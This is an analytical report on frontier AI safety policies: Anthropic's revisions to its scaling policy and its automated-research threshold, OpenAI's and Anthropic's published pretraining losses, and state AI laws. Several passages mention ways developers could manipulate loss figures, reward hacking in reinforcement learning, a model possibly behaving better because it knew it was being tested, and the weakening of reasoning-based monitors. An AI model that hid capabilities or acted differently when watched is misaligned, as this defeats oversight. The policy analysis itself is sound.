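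The table lists the main changes. Most of them come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in November 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Implied pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; full tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
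| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Unconditional pause removed; Risk Reports and public safety goals added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Threshold for automated research clarified; freedom to pause voluntarily spelled out |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Oversight trust can request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten |
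| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised; company must disclose redactions |

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the early changes, most of which loosened a specific requirement. It said, for example, that testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under its security standard, it changed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

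Publishing the thresholds made small failures visible. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

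Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the argument is reasonable if rivals really would carry on. But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". Because it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind, nobody knows which it would have chosen.

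Anthropic said the rewrite would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before joining the company, defended the change publicly. His defence is stronger if the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. Williams and Freund of GovAI, who had always doubted that Anthropic would keep the promise, gave a mixed verdict on the rewrite.

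Other critics said Anthropic had broken their trust. Their complaint has some merit even if the new policy is better, because explaining the change doesn't undo decisions people made earlier. Employees may have joined the company, and policymakers may have been more willing to rely on voluntary rules, partly because of a promise that turned out to be optional.

The two sets of measures differ most at the threshold for automated research, where AI dramatically speeds up AI development.

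| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse by powerful states | Complete ambitious research projects on security | Make a strong argument that even top states could not use the models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Dishonest insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble | Show that even malicious staff with the highest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
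| AI systems with dangerous goals | Test the models' behaviour and inner workings systematically | Make a strong argument that the models have no such goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The middle column mostly lists activities, and the right-hand column lists results. Anthropic could complete every promised activity and still not be safe by its own standard for the industry. But the promises in the middle column should last longer, because keeping them doesn't require the company to stop.

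Anthropic has already met one of its published targets. In February 2026, it set out to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its weapons filters. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026. The company had said it was only moderately confident of success, so the target wasn't trivial, but meeting it didn't require giving up a lead over competitors.

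### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, which appear in an appendix on competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
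| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises don't apply when a close rival has poor safeguards, which is the most dangerous situation in the models of technology races. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

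The first commitment also weakens as the company keeps it, because the company's lead shrinks. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to make its models safe. If rivals continue at their usual speed, Anthropic will lose its lead before the work is done, and the promise will lapse. The commitment can guarantee safety only if the work takes less time than the lead allows.

The second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four competitors and Anthropic is 90% sure that each has contained the risk, it can be only about 66% sure that all four have, assuming the judgements are independent. A company with excellent safeguards could therefore prevent the commitment from applying by keeping them secret. Competitors can help by publishing enough about their safeguards for others to judge them. Anthropic writes that its commitments may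 help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers demonstrate their safety in ways outsiders can check.

If every developer adopted only this second promise, two outcomes would be stable. If all of them had strong safeguards and could see that the others did too, each would have to keep its own. If none had strong safeguards, none would have to delay. The promise can preserve strong safeguards that already exist, but some developer has to adopt them first without the promise requiring it.

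Other companies also have competitor clauses. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework is looser. The company writes that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others across the field adopt similar ones, but it doesn't name an event that would release it from them or the steps it would take first.

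The threshold in Meta's 2025 framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model could already enable the same scenario, Meta's might not count as unique, so it could stay below the threshold without Meta invoking an exception.

If one company released a model with dangerous hacking abilities and hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements after following its procedure, and Google DeepMind could stop applying some of its protocols. If the model were also highly capable, Anthropic would no longer have to match its competitors' safety, because not all of them would be safe. The clauses that allow this are public, so the company could predict these effects before releasing the model.

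Publicity makes the exceptions harder to use quietly. Under its policy, Anthropic could still follow a careless rival, but it would have to disclose this publicly. If it decides that the whole industry is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must explain what it knows about competitors' safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, both the board and the oversight trust must approve the report.

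### Measuring a doubling of progress

The automated-research threshold has changed more often than the others. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and five months later split it into two levels, one for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

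A company can now meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for it to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

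Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling productivity. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. Making two years of progress in one would require an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

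Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to triple the rate of discovery with the same computing power. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and hadn't seen METR's confidential evidence. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by late 2026, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. A company could therefore make its researchers several times as productive and still be below the threshold.

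In July 2026 Anthropic also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier rate without AI, but AI kept it at the earlier rate. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and in this case progress might continue at a steady rate. The reasoning is sensible, but the revision made the threshold harder to reach, and four months later Anthropic declared that it had reached it.

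### The August report and the November declaration

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and its summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Anthropic was expected to correct the public version, which is a modest success for publishing both a report and an outsider's criticism of it.

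A more serious problem arose with the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

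The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have assumed a figure of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. METR objected mainly to how little the public version revealed about such a close judgement.

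Anthropic had published a precise threshold for something that it and METR could measure only roughly, so no measurement could have settled such a close case. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluators also used evidence that they couldn't publish, and most of them concluded that the true figure was around two. They thought AI probably accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but called this a subjective estimate.

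Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings with the US securities regulator show how its position changed. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

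Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Judging from a paragraph the company wrote for investors, one of its public safety thresholds appeared to have been met. Anthropic may have disclosed this in the filing because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors there, whereas its safety policy is voluntary. METR's report may also have influenced the timing of the disclosure.

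The words "or expect" let Anthropic act early. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind the better models is already over, so a company that waits for proof will respond late. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also had METR redact material that included forecasts for future models, and told METR that the aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

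That reason deserves some weight, because details of how a company doubled its pace could help rivals do the same. But the public August report could have given the central estimate as "just under two" while revealing little about methods. That estimate would still have shown rivals that Anthropic was speeding up, and based on the race models, this alone could make them hurry.

### What meeting the threshold changed

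Anthropic's declaration that the threshold had been met activated the company's own plans for this level, such as comprehensive logging, security research and Risk Reports with external review. The declaration didn't require Anthropic to stop. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

It is unclear whether the declaration also activated the promises about competitors. Those promises concern highly capable models, and in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. But the promise for a company in the lead also covers models that it "will imminently develop", so expecting to develop such a model soon could be enough. Even then, Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else was close. A company can therefore declare that its research is accelerating dramatically without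 having a firm obligation to delay anything.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the original share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. That conclusion is consistent with the February rewrite. The new policy has therefore lasted so far, partly because it requires less.

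OpenAI paused frontier training in 2026, which shows that a leading developer can stop for a while, but it is less clear that a published threshold caused the pause. OpenAI's framework requires a halt only at the Critical level, which the company could not rule out for its Astra model in August 2026. If OpenAI paused because of that finding, this would be a rare case of a developer obeying a published threshold even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. Otherwise, the pause was voluntary, like those Anthropic says it remains free to make. In either case, the pause does not prove that a company would hold back long enough for a rival to overtake it.

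### What publication achieved

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped other companies would draw on its safety framework when writing their own. Within two years of the first such policy, most leading developers had one, and California then required the largest to publish theirs. Companies and legislators would have found it very hard to copy or legislate for a document that nobody outside one company had seen.

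The exceptions also spread. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI had competitor clauses by April 2025. Companies facing the same competition could easily reach the same idea separately, so the order doesn't prove that anyone copied. But a published exception, like a published safeguard, shows rivals what a respected competitor considers acceptable.

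Outsiders also correct what companies publish. Readers caught the ambiguity in version 3.0 within weeks, and METR caught the miscounted survey answer. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold definitions have become more detailed. More detail makes it easier to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, provided outsiders can see the evidence.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the promise was public. Publication let people see the change and criticise Anthropic for it, but the criticism came after the decision. Anthropic's rules require it to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can weaken the policy without advance notice.

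There is little evidence that rewriting its policy did Anthropic much harm. Eight months after the rewrite, Mowshowitz read the company's share filing as showing that it had raised $141 billion, was profitable and still had $131 billion on hand. Its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but no evidence links the slowdown to the policy. Investors may even have preferred a company that was free to keep going. The lack of clear harm fits the survey experiments, in which people were fairly forgiving of a leader who abandoned a promise to hold back and gave a reason.

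Anthropic attracted scrutiny partly because it had published a threshold and let outsiders examine it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding alongside the chief executive's own appeals for restraint. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised Anthropic's openness to METR but also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the unredacted evidence. A developer that had neither published a threshold nor allowed outside review would have given journalists and Congress less to ask about, so other companies have an incentive to publish less.

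The harms that matter most may not be visible from outside. A share filing would not show that a researcher turned down a job or that a rival now doubts Anthropic's word. Dario Amodei seems to have moved away from relying on promises alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His company's policy had once promised that it would do this, and the essay proposes legislation that would require it.

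## What followed when OpenAI and Anthropic published capability measurements

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a measure of progress that every developer could use, and Pachocki asked developers to agree on common limits. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own losses, along with reasons not to base a limit on them alone.

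### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers divide the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Pretraining loss is the average over a long text that the model hasn't trained on.

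Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and a model gives the right ones probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. Its losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, for an average of 1.03. If a better model gives the last token 20% instead of 10%, the average falls to 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so it falls from 2.8 to 2.2. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

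OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises the main figures. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

| Model or stage | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the right token |
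|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences can reflect large gains in ability. Between 37% and 47%, OpenAI's models went from an early chatbot to breakthroughs in mathematics. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next window and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. One argument for using loss is that it can signal that something new is coming before anyone has written a test for it. Loss also summarises general ability in one number, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

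### A proposal without a number

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to not crossing a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One example was a successor to current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This is a trigger rule that specifies the test and part of the response, but not the line. OpenAI called for limits again in an essay on 30 November, but still did not name a number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki also did not specify who would decide whether a developer had crossed the limit.

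The window from 0.68 to 0.70, the obvious source for a numerical limit, is a forecast of unknown abilities, some of which may be harmless. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students cooperated when they knew exactly where disaster began. A limit of 0.70 would be just as exact, but nobody could say that a model at 0.69 was dangerous and one at 0.71 was not. Developers would therefore respect the limit only because they had agreed to it or because somebody enforced it.

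Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman also linked the post to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

### What rivals could learn

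Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR analysed them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Any competitor can use these rates to estimate what OpenAI will have next. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of both companies' figures. OpenAI would enter the window at 0.70 about two and a half months later at the 2026 rate, or almost a year and a half later at the earlier rate.

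Such a forecast is rough. METR estimated the acceleration at four to ten times, according to 机器之心. It also found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might partly be due to how the company measured it. OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers now emphasize code more in training, so the later models might look better on this test than they would on ordinary text. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test sample was small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 models that anyone can download and got much the same main result with code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. That somewhat eases the worry about using code, but it doesn't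 rule out a problem with OpenAI's own sample.

OpenAI's figures also gave clues about which research was working. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from the training that follows pretraining. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved quickly again. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory. A rival deciding how to allocate its computing power would be just as interested in that evidence.

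Pachocki acknowledged that the data gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The race models described earlier support the concern, since developers that learn they are close may cut corners. They also suggest that publication could help. Pachocki's post warned that auditing methods would get worse as AI models improved, and if this persuades rivals that the danger is greater than they thought, some may become more willing to hold back.

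### Anthropic answers in kind

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and described this as "responding in kind". The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Anthropic also revealed three unreleased models. The newest, from November, had a loss of 0.225 and was already in use inside the company.

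Anthropic published capability scores as well, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The November model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings available to the public, so the comparison favors Claude. It also leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, whose score Anthropic didn't have.

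A rival can probably learn more from these scores than from the losses. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on Epoch's version of the index. At that rate, Anthropic's internal model is about five months of progress ahead of its public one. Competitors that had judged Anthropic by its products now know they were underestimating it.

### Three objections to a limit on loss

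Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is trained towards the answers that earn rewards. OpenAI's older models illustrate this.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
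| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't capable.

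Pachocki had already listed this weakness, and Ivanov estimates how much it matters. Among the 19 downloadable models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on loss could slow progress substantially, by half at most, but would not stop it.

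Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate loss. Under a limit, a developer would want its model's loss to look high, and could raise the measured loss by changing the last part of pretraining, adding other training goals or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this need weaken the finished product, because customers never use the raw pretrained model. But to lower a capability score, a company must either weaken a product it sells or misreport the result.

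In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could also raise the loss less obviously. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, just below a limit of 0.70. If its developer makes it give the right token a probability of one in a million on 1% of tokens, its average loss rises to about 0.82, and the model appears to be well clear of the limit.

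Auditors could catch many such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to recover abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst cases, but are less sure about a company that changes its training methods for a plausible reason and in doing so also raises the model's loss. A limit based on loss would therefore need auditors with access to some of a company's most valuable secrets, even though the figure is easy to publish.

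The third objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous. If developers can't improve pretraining, they may use much more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

As evidence, Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores improved with the size and strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

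OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring them. Kaplan accepts this but argues that stronger pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. Results from four models from one company can't settle which danger is greater, so it is too early to say whether a limit on pretraining would make AI safer or more dangerous overall.

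Larsen and colleagues also argue that a limit on the models companies train might not last, because companies could still discover better training methods and save them for later. Someone could steal or leak those methods, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up very quickly. The longer the agreement lasted, the more a company would gain by breaking it. Larsen and colleagues propose limiting research on pretraining methods too, although research would be harder for outsiders to observe than a training run.

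Larsen and colleagues still think developers should adopt the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They believe other ways of slowing AI would work better, but that a real standard could be improved over time. This is a fair argument if the companies would otherwise agree to nothing, but a weaker one if a limit on loss takes the place of a broader agreement, a risk they mention but consider small.

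### Why the companies' figures don't match

Readers can compare only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, because each company used its own test text and its own units. Anthropic's losses, between about 0.2 and 0.3, therefore can't be judged better than OpenAI's, between about 0.7 and 1.

Part of the difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their models' average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the second model, even though both predict the passage equally well.

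Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. When Davidmanheim objected, three OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment wasn't hard and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. Part of his complaint was that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair to them. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared test text for all the leading developers.

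A shared scale would make a common limit possible, but it would also show exactly who was ahead and by how much, which the present confusion partly hides. An evaluator could keep that information hidden by measuring every developer's models on the same text and publishing only whether each was within the limit. This would give up some of the openness that let outsiders criticise the figures, and all the companies would have to trust the evaluator.

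### The evidence Anthropic withheld in November

Anthropic had been much more guarded a month before it published its loss curve. METR disclosed in its November assessment that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic did so because of the risk of speeding up rivals, the same risk Pachocki decided to accept.

METR had negotiated permission to share its main conclusions about risk freely, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

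Readers therefore got an independent judgement of Anthropic without most of the evidence behind it, while OpenAI published evidence without an independent measurement. Anyone could analyse OpenAI's published losses, and critics found weaknesses within hours, but nobody could repeat the test without the company's private code. The two kinds of disclosure would be more useful together, because an evaluator could confirm the figures and the public could debate what they mean.

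Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected, without inside information, that the full METR report contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic withheld figures in early November that it published in early December. It may have redacted more than it needed to the first time, or OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted it to publish, because a company that keeps its curve secret after a rival has published starts to look uncooperative. Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to publish, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI.

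### Reciprocity and racing

Anthropic's reply fits the hope that openness by one developer will encourage openness by others. But this is a favourable case, because both companies had already supported slowing AI development and Anthropic had some practice in publishing internal data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, covered how much AI research AI itself was doing, how well people oversaw AI agents, and how the company divided its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that release on 17 September, two months before OpenAI's. A developer that wanted to overtake both companies could study all these figures and publish nothing in return.

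The exchange made the disagreement more precise. Anthropic wants to keep loss as an early warning but combine it with the capabilities of fully trained models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside each company would check the figures. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as model performance. But a rule with several measures takes longer to negotiate than a rule with one, and developers had not agreed on a common limit by 6 December 2026.

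Anthropic did show some restraint during these two weeks. According to 机器之心, it announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. OpenAI had also paused frontier training in 2026. A visible delay may reassure rivals more than a loss curve does. There is no evidence that OpenAI's figures prompted Anthropic's.

Two weeks is too short to show whether the disclosures made racing more or less likely. If a developer read OpenAI's figures and decided to speed up, outsiders might not notice until it released a model months later. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effect of the disclosures from a trend already under way, since OpenAI's losses had been falling rapidly for nine months before it published the figures.

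## What the law makes public and what goes only to regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which measurements to publish in November and December 2026, but laws now limit their choice over whether to disclose other parts of their trigger rules. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a third state law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act applies to similar models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with it.

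### What each law requires

The three state laws share much of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares that law with the other two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, also covers the European rules.

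| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | Above 10^25, plus any the EU's AI Office designates |
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any size |
| Line | Company sets its own and publishes it | Same | Same | Company sets its own risk tiers; full version to officials, public summary where needed |
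| Test | Company publishes its general method; outside testers optional | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators required, with exceptions |
| Reading | Public summary of results at release | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Full report to officials at release, public summary where needed |
| Response | Company publishes its approach and must follow it | Same | Same | Company must not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable |
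| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Similar | Same as California | Commercial secrets, effectiveness of safeguards |
| Only to officials | Risks from internal use, usually every three months; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Full documents; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
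| Changing the framework | Publish new version and reasons within 30 days | Similar | Same as California | Full version and log of changes to officials within five working days |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they let companies set their own capability thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, so a company can satisfy the law with a vague threshold.

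SB 53 gives a published framework legal force by requiring a large developer to "comply with" it. A company that breaks its own rule breaks state law, which should make the rule last longer. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove any promise precise enough to break. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law required it only to explain the change. Anthropic's own policy doesn't allow a 30-day delay in publishing changes.

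SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It is unclear whether the ban covers a true statement that hides how close a measurement is to a threshold. For example, Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace, when its private estimate was just under a twofold speedup.

Under the state laws, the public gets a summary of a model's test results when the company releases the model. If the company only uses the model internally, the summary goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the state's public records law. This fits models of an AI race fairly well, because results from an unreleased model reveal the most about a company's lead and so are the most likely to make rivals hurry. But it also means the public doesn't see results for the models that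 companies use to speed up their own research.

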